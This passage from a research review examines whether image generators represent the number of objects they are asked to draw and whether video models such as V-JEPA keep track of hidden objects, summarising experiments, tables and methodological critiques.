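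For comparison, their simulated estimator multiplies the requested number by a random factor whose logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.30 to 0.45. Its errors therefore grow in proportion to the number, as in the approximate number system. It would put 12 and 25 in the right order about 88 to 96 per cent of the time, but 16 and 20 only 64 to 70 per cent of the time. Over all requests from 12 to 25, its order score is between 0.72 and 0.80, allowing for the mistakes people make when they count crowded pictures.

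The table shows the results for 16 kinds of object, with people doing the counting.

| Generator | Order, 2–8 | Order, 12–25 | Order, pairs that include 30 | Exactly right, 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 4% |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 21% |
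| Simulated estimator | 0.85–0.92 | 0.72–0.80 | – | 5–7% |

In all five generators, the number of objects drawn follows the number requested when that number is small. This stops soon after ten in FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but continues up to 25 in FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image, about as loosely as in the simulated estimator. SDXL is in between. It did better (0.78) on objects chosen because a detector could pick them out easily, so the range depends on the object as well as the generator. Most of the generators handle requests for thirty poorly.

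The estimates are imprecise because they cover only 16 kinds of object. The 95 per cent interval for requests from 12 to 25 is 0.62 to 0.84 for FLUX.2 [klein] and 0.43 to 0.69 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The difference between the two best generators and the two worst is more reliable, because it holds when they are compared on the same objects. Qwen-Image is also exactly right much more often than the estimator, mostly on requests for twelve, perhaps because many things come in dozens.

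### The layout stays but the count drifts

To find out what a large number word does in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Yue and Vance compared the effect of changing the number with the effect of changes that should not affect the count. They measured how much of the layout stayed the same by shrinking the pictures from before and after each change to a 24 by 24 grid of grey squares and correlating them. They measured changes in the count on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 objects to about 16 is a change of 0.43.

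| What changed | Layout kept (1 = all) | Change in count, requests for 4 and 8 | Change in count, requests for 12, 20 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| The starting noise | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| "Twelve" became "12", and so on | 0.76 | – | 0.52 |
| Only the fine detail of the noise | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Nothing (people counted again) | – | 0.12 | 0.12 |

When a prompt asked for only a few objects, changing the number affected the count more than anything else, and in the right direction. Above ten, writing the same number in digits instead of words changed the count at least as much as asking for a different number. In pairwise comparisons of nine requests from 12 to 30, the larger request produced more objects only half the time. The number word still affects the picture, as almost any edit to the prompt would, but the count no longer depends on its value.

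For the fourth row of the table, Yue and Vance kept the broad light and dark regions of the starting noise and replaced everything finer than about an eighth of the picture's width. This replaced 98 per cent of the noise's variance but preserved the layout about as well as changing the number in the prompt did. For numbers above ten, it changed the count about two-thirds as much as changing the number did, although the interval for that ratio is wide (0.38 to 1.20).

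So the coarse noise largely determines where a crowd goes, while finer noise affects how many objects it contains. Fine noise may determine whether two neighbouring shapes become one object or two. Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Generate Multiple Objects from Dense and Occluded Layouts* that overlapping objects in crowded scenes merge into indistinguishable structures even when the picture looks plausible.

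### Does the starting noise set the count?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues attributed a larger role to the noise. They used a version of FLUX.1 [dev] that they had trained further on 5,000 of their pasted drawings, and combined 100 starting noises with 3,000 prompts each. When the prompts asked for 30 to 50 objects, many of the noises tended to produce a particular number whatever the prompt asked for. One usually led to 23 objects and another to 40. These numbers were the same in a version trained on 100,000 drawings. Objects also appeared in nearly the same places each time the same noise was used. In pictures with one more object, most of the existing positions stayed the same and a new one was added.

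Both studies find that the noise fixes the layout, but they differ on whether it also fixes the count. The training pictures may explain the difference. The pasted drawings never overlap, so fixing their positions also fixes their number. In a photograph of a crowded shelf, the same broad layout can hold twelve pitchers or seventeen.

Even in their model, something besides the noise must influence the count. A generator that drew 25 objects for every request from 1 to 50 would be off by 12.5 on average, but theirs was off by 4.3. The number word apparently sets a rough range, and the noise strongly influences where in that range the count falls.

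Other researchers have used the noise to correct counts. *D2D* (2025) adjusts the starting noise using feedback from an object detector. With SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, this corrected 42 per cent of pictures with too few objects and 40 per cent of those with too many. *Mitigating Noise-Induced Layout Priors for Object Counting in Diffusion Models* adjusts the noise to suit the requested number, then adjusts the attention between picture and prompt in the early steps. It finds that the noise shapes the layout through this attention.

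### From the word to the picture

In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the network that encodes the prompt distinguishes large numbers, so a failure to do so would not explain why a large number word loses its effect. Yue and Vance trained a probe on the prompt summary from CLIP, one of the generator's text encoders, and tested it on number words left out of its training. The probe correctly ordered 89 per cent of pairs of large numbers, compared with 98 per cent of pairs of small ones.

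The number word also reaches the generator early enough to affect the count. Yue and Vance switched the number in the prompt for only five of the 40 steps. Small numbers changed the count in the right direction only during the earliest steps. During those same steps, a large number changed the count in 64 per cent of pictures, but only 46 per cent of those changes were in the right direction. The generator's input therefore contains the order of large numbers, but the generator does not use it, so that order does not meet the strictest of Baker and colleagues' standards for representation.

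Strengthening the number word's influence on the image helps with small numbers. *ATHENA* (Sepehri, Mehradfar and colleagues, 2026) pauses partway through generation and uses another model to count the emerging objects. If a request for eight is producing six, it starts again from the same noise. At each early step, it then calculates the generator's predictions for "eight" and "six" and uses the difference between them to push the image further toward "eight". This and simpler versions of the method raised accuracy by up to 22 per cent on requests for up to ten objects.

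Yue and Vance tried a similar method on requests for larger numbers. After strengthening, pairs of pictures for two and four objects had an order of 0.88, but pairs for 12 and 25 had only 0.41. They also took the difference between the generator's predictions for "four" and "two" and added it to a request for twelve. If that difference meant "more", the count should have risen, but the typical count fell from eight to four. The difference seems to push pictures towards four in particular, so this generator may have learned separate associations for small numbers instead of a general representation of more and fewer.

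*DifFRACT* found something closer to a number scale in FLUX.1 [schnell]. It trained sparse networks to imitate parts of the generator, then used them to trace which features of the prompt activate which features of the picture. One picture feature was about equally active for three apples and five apples but only a fifth as active for one apple, so it seems to represent "several". Among the prompt features, "three apples" mainly activated one for "three" and, to a lesser extent, those for "two" and "several". "Five apples" activated features for every number from two to eight.

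The researchers then strengthened the features for one number at a time while the prompt asked for five objects. A person who did not know which features they had strengthened counted the objects in the resulting images.

| Strengthened number | Average objects drawn |
|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Larger numbers produced more objects, but strengthening "five" moved the count away from five. Strengthening any feature this much might add objects, which would explain why "four" and "five" overshot, but not why "three" lowered the count. The researchers tried only one strength and no number above seven, so every number they tested was within the range that all five of Yue and Vance's generators follow.

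### Can training supply the missing link?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues concluded that the diffusion method itself limits counting, because more data and larger generators did not help. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, found that more data can help, at least for small numbers. They trained small generators from scratch on computer-drawn scenes of one to ten spheres, and gave the number as one of ten labels instead of a word. With 2,000 pictures, the generators were almost always right, but largely because they had memorised the pictures. With 10,000 or 50,000, they could no longer memorise the pictures and had not yet learned to count, so accuracy fell sharply. It recovered with 100,000.

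Colours and positions were much easier to learn than number. In scenes with two objects, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent at every size of training set. Counting was hard partly because ten objects can be arranged in so many ways, and restricting the spheres to a few fixed places improved accuracy greatly. What the generators learned about number also depended on the colours they had seen it with. The more combinations of colour and number Jeong and colleagues left out of training, the worse the generators did on those combinations, although most of their errors were off by one object.

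Further training of an existing generator has worked less well. When Jeong and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 captioned pictures, its training error kept falling while its counting got worse. Yue and Vance trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 1,653 of its own pictures, labelled with their true counts. When people counted the objects it drew for large requests, the counts followed the order of the requested numbers no better than those for a copy trained on the same pictures with the labels shuffled. The shuffled copy drew 33 to 36 objects for every request from 12 to 25, so the generator can draw large crowds but can't connect them with large number words.

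Zhao, Wang and colleagues also trained generators on pictures in which objects filled a seven-by-seven grid from the top left, so the number alone determined which squares to fill. The best of three generators still drew exactly the right number only 52.7 per cent of the time, although it was off by just 0.72 objects on average. This pattern looks more like estimation than counting.

They also tested whether a generator can recognise the number of objects in a finished picture. They added noise to a picture of rabbits and checked which caption, from "1 rabbit" to "50 rabbits", helped the generator predict the noise best. FLUX.1 [dev] picked the right caption 2.5 per cent of the time, and 3.3 per cent after further training, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. On a quicker first pass, the right number was among its top 20 candidates 46 per cent of the time before the training and 54 per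 cent after it, compared with 40 per cent for guessing. Any information the generator has about number is only weakly accessible through this test.

### Giving the number as a layout

Yue and Vance got much more accurate counts by putting the requested number of objects into the starting noise. They cut an object out of a picture generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5, arranged the requested number of copies in a grid, and mixed the grid with noise to make a blend that was 91 per cent noise. They then ran the last 31 of the 40 steps with the ordinary prompt. People counted exactly the right number of objects in 59 per cent of the pictures, compared with 4 per cent of those generated from the prompt alone.

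Describing the grid in the prompt, for example as twelve objects in three rows of four, did not produce the same improvement. According to a detector, no wording of the number produced the right count more than 6.9 per cent of the time. A grid of plain ellipses in the object's average colour produced the right count 24 per cent of the time, and a grid of the object itself did so 52 per cent of the time.

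They also tested prompts that conflicted with the grid. Stable Diffusion 3.5, SDXL and FLUX.1 [dev] drew the number in the prompt in at most 3.5 per cent of pictures and kept the number in the grid in 50 to 64 per cent, after allowing for chance. But when the prompt named a different object of similar shape, Stable Diffusion 3.5 repainted most of the grid as that object in 75 per cent of pictures. This comparison favours the grid because it enters near the end of the steps in which number words have an effect. But even when Yue and Vance introduced the grid earlier, words for large numbers barely changed the count.

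Zhao, Wang and colleagues used a related method in both training and generation. A program chose one box for each requested object and reduced the noise inside the boxes to a tenth of its strength. On their drawings, this raised accuracy from 20.0 to 85.3 per cent overall, and from 3.8 to 75 per cent for requests of more than thirty objects. On more natural scenes with two to six objects, a gentler version raised accuracy from 74.8 to 86.3 per cent.

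In both methods, a separate program does the counting. The generator draws one object at each marked place, so it keeps the objects apart reasonably well, but it can draw seventeen objects without representing the number seventeen. High accuracy with a prepared layout is therefore evidence that the generator individuates objects, but little evidence that it represents their number.

### More and fewer, or how many?

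The evidence favours the view that image generators working without a prepared layout have a graded sense of quantity rather than exact numbers. All five generators that Yue and Vance studied have this sense for small numbers, and FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image have it up to about 25. Above ten, the number of objects in a Stable Diffusion 3.5 picture seems to be mostly a by-product of how the noise turns into a scene.

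The two generators with the longest range use language models to encode the prompt, while the others use the older encoders CLIP and T5. Better encoding of numbers might explain their longer range, but the generators also differ in size and training, and Stable Diffusion 3.5's encoder already represents large numbers in nearly the right order. A better test would change only the encoder.

Even the graded sense may not be a sense of number. In training data, larger number words probably tend to accompany more crowded pictures, so a generator could learn to fill more of the frame without representing how many things are in it. None of these experiments holds total area and density constant to rule this out, as the best tests of infants do. One could prompt for different numbers of objects while specifying their combined size, and check whether the count still follows the number word.

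## Are video models surprised when a hidden object vanishes?

When researchers give a video model a violation-of-expectation test, they measure its prediction error instead of looking time, the measure used with infants. They call this error "surprise", although it is only a distance between two lists of numbers.

Many recent studies follow the procedure that Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They tested V-JEPA, Meta's feature predictor. From a few frames of video, called the context, the model predicts the features of the frames that come next. The error is the average difference between these predictions and the features of the real frames. The program then moves forward two frames and repeats the process until the video ends. The average over the whole video is its error, *E*, and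 each pair of matched videos gets a surprise score:

surprise score = *E*(impossible) − *E*(possible)

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen. It comes out on the other side in the possible video and never reappears in the impossible one. The errors below are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Error, ball comes out | Error, ball never comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls towards the screen | 0.55 | 0.55 |
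| Ball is behind the screen | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Ball should come out | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Ball should roll on | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Ball should have left the picture | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.560 | 0.568 |

The videos are identical until the ball should come out, so the errors are the same up to then. The surprise score is 0.568 − 0.560 = 0.008. A positive score counts as correct. A model's accuracy is the percentage of pairs with a positive score, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

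Measured surprise scores are small. On 60 pairs of permanence videos, V-JEPA's error averaged 0.560 for the possible videos and was 0.0078 higher for the impossible ones. Errors on the possible videos had a standard deviation of 0.016, about twice that difference, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. If the errors are normally distributed, an impossible video would have a larger error than an unrelated possible video only about 65 per cent of the time. Comparing each impossible video with its matching possible one removes most of this variation. Using each video's largest error instead of its average also helps, and would raise the 65 per cent to about 86.

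Even when the videos are matched, a model can pass for the wrong reason. IntPhys, the best-known of these tests, therefore groups its videos in fours, so that an outcome possible in one pair is impossible in the other. In an example from its successor, a rolling ball either changes course or goes straight. It must change course if a brick blocks its path and go straight if there is no brick. A model whose error is larger whenever the ball changes course would get one pair right and the other wrong.

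### V-JEPA on the older tests

V-JEPA learns by predicting the features of hidden blocks of a video from the visible parts, without labels for objects or physics. Garrido and colleagues found that it was right on 98 per cent of pairs in IntPhys, which has simple computer-drawn scenes; 66 per cent in GRASP, which has simulated scenes covering ten physical properties; and 62 per cent in InfLevel-lab, which has filmed scenes.

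VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-72B. The researchers could not measure the language models' prediction error, so they showed each model both videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Qwen2-VL often gave each video a probability close to one half. Gemini did not choose a video on 10 to 15 per cent of questions, for example answering that both were plausible, and the researchers counted these responses as errors.

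Untrained networks are a necessary control because a test can contain accidental cues. Garrido and colleagues compared five smaller V-JEPA models to 20 networks with random weights.

| Property | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Permanence | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Continuity (no jumps in position) | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
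| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Support (unsupported objects fall) | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |

V-JEPA clearly leads on object permanence in all three tests. On GRASP, though, the untrained networks score above 50 per cent, so part of the 66 per cent average comes from cues that need no learning.

V-JEPA did not reliably beat the untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. It may have failed these InfLevel-lab tests because the videos first show the objects in a separate event, which V-JEPA can't remember. V-JEPA does best when a single object disappears or changes shape, and worst when it has to predict what one object does to another, as in the solidity and collision tests.

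V-JEPA models trained on only 128 hours of instructional videos were right more than 70 per cent of the time on every IntPhys property. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a model can learn such expectations without built-in knowledge of objects. But they kept the amount of computation fixed, so training repeated the same 128 hours until the model had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. The kind of video also mattered, since a model trained only on short clips of hand movements scored close to chance.

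The exact scores are less reliable because of how the researchers chose the context length. For each model and property, they reported the length that gave the highest accuracy, which they could know only from the test results. With a single length throughout, V-JEPA's scores dropped a little but stayed well above chance.

The best lengths also limit what we can conclude about hidden objects. V-JEPA did well with only two frames of context, from which it predicted the next 14. On IntPhys the whole window covers about two seconds. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model can more easily carry a visible ball forward in a long prediction than remember one that went out of sight early in a long context. So V-JEPA's success on IntPhys is evidence that it can predict through a brief disappearance, but not that it can keep track of a hidden object for long.

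### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. It covers permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and other properties), continuity and solidity. The main set has 1,012 videos. Another 344 are held out with private answers, so researchers can get a score on them only by submitting results to Meta's leaderboard.

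The table gives accuracy in per cent on the old test and the new one. A dash marks a score the researchers did not report.

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | features | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | features | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | compressed video | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
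| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | text | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | – | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

Most of the models' scores on the main set are even weaker than they look, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. If a predictor guessed on all 506 pairs in 12 independent runs, its best run would score about 53.6 per cent on average. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 scored 53.8 per cent. People also had a harder task, because each person judged videos one at a time, while the video predictors compared matched pairs.

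Cosmos-Predict1, a video generator, scored 85.4 per cent on the original IntPhys, close to V-JEPA 2. Garrido and colleagues had argued that predicting learned features was the key to V-JEPA's success, and VideoMAEv2's failure supported this. But Cosmos was trained to predict future frames in a compressed form designed for producing pictures. Training a model to predict the future may matter too.

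Bordes and colleagues think the models' scores collapse on IntPhys 2 partly because objects stay hidden for longer, so the models must remember more. The models also scored close to chance when the camera was still, so camera movement is not the whole explanation. V-JEPA reached 68 per cent on permanence with a moving camera and V-JEPA 2 reached 75 per cent on continuity, but these are best results on small subsets.

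### Newer scores on IntPhys 2

Later studies of video predictors have found little improvement. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, found that V-JEPA 2 scored 52 per cent. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes to recognise impossible events from the activations of three video generators and several other video models. Every model scored roughly 55 to 68 per cent, and the generators did about as well as the models trained only to represent video. Probes on the generators' compressed input did no better than chance, so the weak signal arose inside the generators.

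Multimodal language models have the additional problem that nearly all their training videos show possible events. Wang, Hu and colleagues argue in *PhysMRV* (2026) that this makes them favour the answer "plausible" whatever the video shows. Always giving that answer scores 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, so *From Priors to Perception* (2026) also reports the gap between accuracy on possible and impossible videos. Wang, Hu and colleagues improved the answers of models such as Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, without further training, by giving them physical rules retrieved from similar videos.

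The closest evidence for the newest commercial models comes from a related test, IntPhys-X, in which every question requires combining sight and sound. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*. On the questions that come without preceding examples, Google's Gemini-4 Argon averaged 65.3 per cent and Meta's own model, JEP-AV, 65.5. People scored 84 to 99 per cent, depending on the type of question. These figures aren't comparable with IntPhys 2 scores, but they suggest that models still perform worse than people.

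The highest reported score on IntPhys 2 comes from networks trained on still images. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, ran four such networks on one frame at a time and measured how smoothly their features changed between frames. In each pair of videos, they treated the one with less smooth changes as impossible. The individual networks were right on 58.8 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 57.5 for V-JEPA 2. A majority vote scored 77.5 per cent, and following the most confident network scored 93.3.

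The four networks' individual scores are a safer guide than their combined scores. If the networks made independent errors, a majority vote with ties settled by a coin toss would be right on about 66 per cent of pairs, and at least one network would be right on about 98 per cent. A combined score of 93.3 is much closer to the second figure than the first. The individual scores show that a system can match the best video predictor without any memory of what went behind the screen.

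Internò and colleagues also compared one network's signal with recordings of adults' brain activity. In an impossible event, one object went behind a screen and two came out. While the object was hidden, the brain signal stayed high, but the network's fell almost to zero. Both signals rose after the objects reappeared. The network evidently responds to visible irregularities, whereas people keep some record of the hidden object.

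### Does the error rise where the violation happens?

A correct surprise score could come from any difference between two videos, including flickering in a corner of the picture. To test for this, Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked when and where each violation occurred. They found the first frame in which the object differed between the possible and impossible videos, then marked the patches where it differed from that frame on. If a ball fails to come out from behind a screen, these are the patches where the ball should be. They then calculated a global score from all the predicted patches and a local score from the marked patches alone.

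One model they tested was a small V-JEPA they had trained on videos from infants' head cameras. They gave an early version of it 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, a set of simple simulated events.

| | Local score correct | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Global score correct** | 47 | 19 |
| **Global score wrong** | 24 | 60 |

The two scores had opposite signs on 43 pairs, or 28.7 per cent. In one pair, the global score was barely positive (0.0007) while the local score was clearly negative (−0.032), so the model got credit for an error elsewhere in the scene. In another, the local score was positive (0.069), but errors elsewhere made the global score negative (−0.017).

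This model was a poor test of whether correct answers have the right cause, because it was right on only 44 per cent of pairs by the global score and 47 per cent by the local score. The two scores agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs both before any training and after further training. But agreement is informative only when a model does better than chance, and accuracy was still close to 50 per cent after further training.

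Some of the other models scored lower locally than globally. On continuity, a V-JEPA trained on a different collection of infants' videos fell from about 80 per cent globally to 54 locally, which means much of its apparent success came from outside the places where the violation was visible. The larger V-JEPA trained on internet videos rose from about 68 to 73, so its correct answers do seem to depend on the violation itself.

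The local score can be misleading too. On one pair from IntPhys, three models had a smaller error in the marked patches of the impossible video. Xu and Cai suspect this happened because only the possible video had a moving object there. An empty floor is easier to predict than a rolling ball, so a model that does not predict whether the ball will return could have a smaller error when it doesn't.

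*PhysTrace* (2026) tested whether methods could find the moment of the violation in IntPhys 2 videos. A method based on prediction error succeeded 44.9 per cent of the time. A method built on Gemini succeeded 77.4 per cent of the time overall and 68.4 per cent on violations of permanence.

### Error that follows the motion

A model's prediction error can depend on how an object moves but not on whether the movement is possible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They rendered a ball falling toward a solid platform or an opening, and in each case the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. V-JEPA 2 saw the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the rest.

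| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Solid platform** | possible, larger error | impossible, smaller error |
| **Opening** | impossible, larger error | possible, smaller error |

V-JEPA 2's average error was larger when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. This looks like knowledge of gravity when the ball is over the opening, but over the platform it looks as if the model expected balls to pass through solid objects. Testing only the opening would have suggested that the model had the right expectation.

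Hristov and colleagues also used a single threshold, classifying a video as impossible if the model's error exceeded it. This method was correct 80.7 per cent of the time over the opening and 27.1 per cent on the platform, and it wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of possible videos. In a separate set of videos, changes unrelated to physics affected the error of a smaller V-JEPA 2. Freezing one frame for a whole clip raised the error, and changing the colours throughout lowered it.

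V-JEPA 2 may still contain some information about what is physically possible. Hristov and colleagues trained probes on its activations for IntPhys 2 videos, and the probes were right 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent for VideoMAEv2 and 50.0 per cent for simple pixel statistics. When they used only videos with unaltered colours and brightness, it was uncertain whether V-JEPA 2 did better than pixel statistics.

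V-JEPA's score of 98 per cent on IntPhys can't be explained by a preference for certain movements, because the test groups its videos in fours and a model relying on that preference would score 50 per cent. Such a preference is a greater worry in tests without that balance. Prediction error is also only indirect evidence about a hidden object, so *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) reads the object from a video predictor's activations instead.

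### Models with objects built in

Some researchers build separate objects into a model instead of waiting for them to emerge. ADEPT, which Kevin Smith and colleagues presented in 2019, converts each picture into a rough description of its objects, then uses probabilistic reasoning about physics to predict what they should do next. The researchers compared its surprise with people's judgements of the same events.

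PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues presented in 2022, has less built in than ADEPT. It receives outlines that separate the objects in each picture, but learns from videos how objects behave, which makes it closer to V-JEPA. V-JEPA, however, also has to learn which patches belong together. Piloto's team created Physical Concepts to test PLATO.

ADEPT and PLATO already represent objects separately, so their surprise scores test how well they predict what objects do. V-JEPA could get a positive score from surface statistics, without representing separate objects.

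V-JEPA's results on Physical Concepts are also uneven. Xu and Cai found that two large V-JEPA models kept fairly high accuracy on whether objects stay unchanged, even with the local score. But all four V-JEPA models they tested scored below 50 per cent on whether objects keep moving in the same direction.

### Training on what infants see

Infants develop expectations about hidden objects after seeing much less than these models do, so researchers have asked whether the kind of video matters. Su and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They compared the model with others on IntPhys 2.

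| Model | Training video | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam | 50% |
| VideoMAE (predicts pixels) | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of instructional videos | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | over a million hours of mixed video | 52% |

Training on infants' videos did not improve performance on IntPhys 2, but this test could hardly have detected a benefit. The model trained on 128 hours of instructional videos was right more than 70 per cent of the time on the original IntPhys, so a model can have some of the relevant expectations and still fail IntPhys 2.

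Xu and Cai used easier tests. They trained their own model on BabyView, 868 hours of head-camera recordings from children aged 6 to 36 months. Training raised the model's local accuracy on IntPhys from about 50 per cent to the mid-50s, but it stayed near 50 on Physical Concepts. The larger V-JEPA trained on internet videos did much better.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of infants' videos, because the models also differed in size and amount of training. Xu and Cai's BabyView model had about a seventh as many parameters in its main network as the larger V-JEPA and processed about a hundredth as many clips. They estimate that it processed roughly 1,500 hours of video, counting repeats, and that the SAYCam model processed only about 260. Garrido and colleagues' model trained on 128 hours of video processed 30 years' worth, counting repeats, which is about 175 times as much as the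 BabyView model. A fairer test would train models of the same size for equally long, some on infants' videos and others on internet videos.

Su and colleagues suggest that video alone may leave out feedback that infants depend on. A baby learns how moving its head and reaching for things change what it sees, whereas V-JEPA learns only from recordings of other people's movements.

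## What does a video model keep of an object it cannot see?

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (October 2026), Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar looked directly at what a video model predicted for the place where an object was hidden, which a surprise score doesn't show.

Xie and Alanwar tested V-JEPA 2, which has an encoder that turns the visible patches of a video into features and a predictor that predicts the features of the missing patches. They drew scenes in which a ball moves along a straight path, and partway through they removed the strip around that path from the model's input. The ball could then either carry on inside the strip or vanish. Everything outside the strip is identical in both cases, so the model receives the same input and makes the same prediction.

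1. The encoder processes the visible part of the video, and the predictor guesses the features inside the strip.
2. The encoder processes each complete future, which gives the features the strip would have with the ball and without it.
3. The researchers check which of the two the guess is closer to, at the place where the ball should be.

They repeated this for every 0.27 seconds of video in 60 scenes, without training the model any further.

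A model's prediction can be closer to the future with the ball for reasons unrelated to memory, so the researchers ran the same scenes without ever drawing a ball. They also calculated the score a model would get by copying the features from the last moment before the strip disappeared. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the result was closer to the future with the ball, for the middle-sized of three versions of V-JEPA 2.

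| Seconds since the ball was last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Moving ball, never drawn | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Moving ball, last view copied | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 |
| Stationary ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 |
| Stationary ball, never drawn | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| Stationary ball, last view copied | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 |

The predictor loses a moving ball almost at once. At the start, 92 per cent of scenes with a ball were classified as containing one, but so were 30 per cent of scenes without a ball, so the first figure is partly bias. Over the same interval, the smallest version fell from 58 per cent to 0 and the largest from 98 per cent to 17, so increasing the model's size didn't solve the problem. The predictor keeps a stationary ball in some scenes, but less often than copying the last view would.

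The predictor did even worse with containers. In these scenes, an opaque box closed over the ball, either moved or stayed put, and then opened. When the box had moved, its predicted contents matched a ball in 5 per cent of scenes after half a second and in none after two seconds. When the box had stayed put, they matched in 3 to 17 per cent of scenes.

These percentages exaggerate how abruptly the ball disappears, because each scene counts as either "ball" or "no ball". Xie and Alanwar also calculated where the guess *g* lies on a line between the features without the ball, *a*, and the features with it, *p*:

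position = (*g* − *a*) · (*p* − *a*) / |*p* − *a*|²

This measure is 0 if the guess matches the empty strip and 1 if it matches the strip with the ball. For a moving ball, it averaged 0.48 after 0.27 seconds, just under halfway, and no scene counted as "ball" at that point. After 2.93 seconds it still averaged 0.33, compared with 0.13 when there had never been a ball. A trace of the ball therefore remains, but the guess still looks more like an empty floor than a ball.

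### Hiding most of the picture

V-JEPA 2 learned from videos with about 90 per cent of the patches missing, and each missing block stayed missing for the whole clip. The test above instead leaves nearly the whole frame visible, so the predictor may fill the gap by extending whatever surrounds it at that moment, without using the ball's past. Consistent with this, when the researchers showed the model the ball again in the last four frames, its guess changed only in the slot next to those frames, where the share of scenes with a ball rose from 0 to 15 per cent.

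They then made the test more like the models' training. They removed one block of the picture for the whole clip, showed the ball approaching it for 2.1 seconds, and removed a random 90 per cent of the rest of the frame. The middle-sized model kept the moving ball in at least 87 per cent of scenes for 1.1 seconds, but the smallest and largest models still lost it within 0.3 seconds. The test conditions therefore partly explain the near-instant loss in the middle-sized model. It is unclear why the largest model didn't improve.

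### The encoder still has the information

A probe on the encoder's features identified whether a closed box contained the ball with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy for the full 3.5 seconds after the box closed. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so this doesn't show that the information would survive once the frames in which the ball went in had left the input. But the predictor draws on the same clip, including those frames.

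When the researchers applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's guess for the inside of the box, it detected the ball in 2 per cent of scenes after half a second and in none later. A new probe, trained on the guesses themselves, separated scenes with a ball in the box from control scenes at least 99 per cent of the time. The predictor's output therefore depends on whether a ball went in, but it doesn't mark the ball's presence the way the encoder's features do.

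The encoder's features also kept little information about a coin hidden in a real hand. Xie and Alanwar added a coin to footage of an open palm that then closed. A probe on the features detected the coin 75 to 89 per cent of the time while the palm was open, but only 56 to 59 per cent of the time after it closed. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

### What training adds

The researchers then trained only the predictor for 3,000 steps, with 12 computer-drawn scenes per step, many of which showed a ball entering a box that later opened. Afterwards, the predictor's guess matched a ball in the box in every test scene, for up to 2.93 seconds, and almost never in the control scenes. This high score is unsurprising because the same program drew the training and test scenes. With backgrounds from real video, the guess matched a ball in the box in 85 to 97 per cent of scenes.

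The predictor seems to have learned in training to predict that hidden balls stay put or keep moving, even when the evidence changes. When the last four frames of the strip showed that the ball was gone, the trained predictor still placed a ball in the gap in 65 to 100 per cent of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds.

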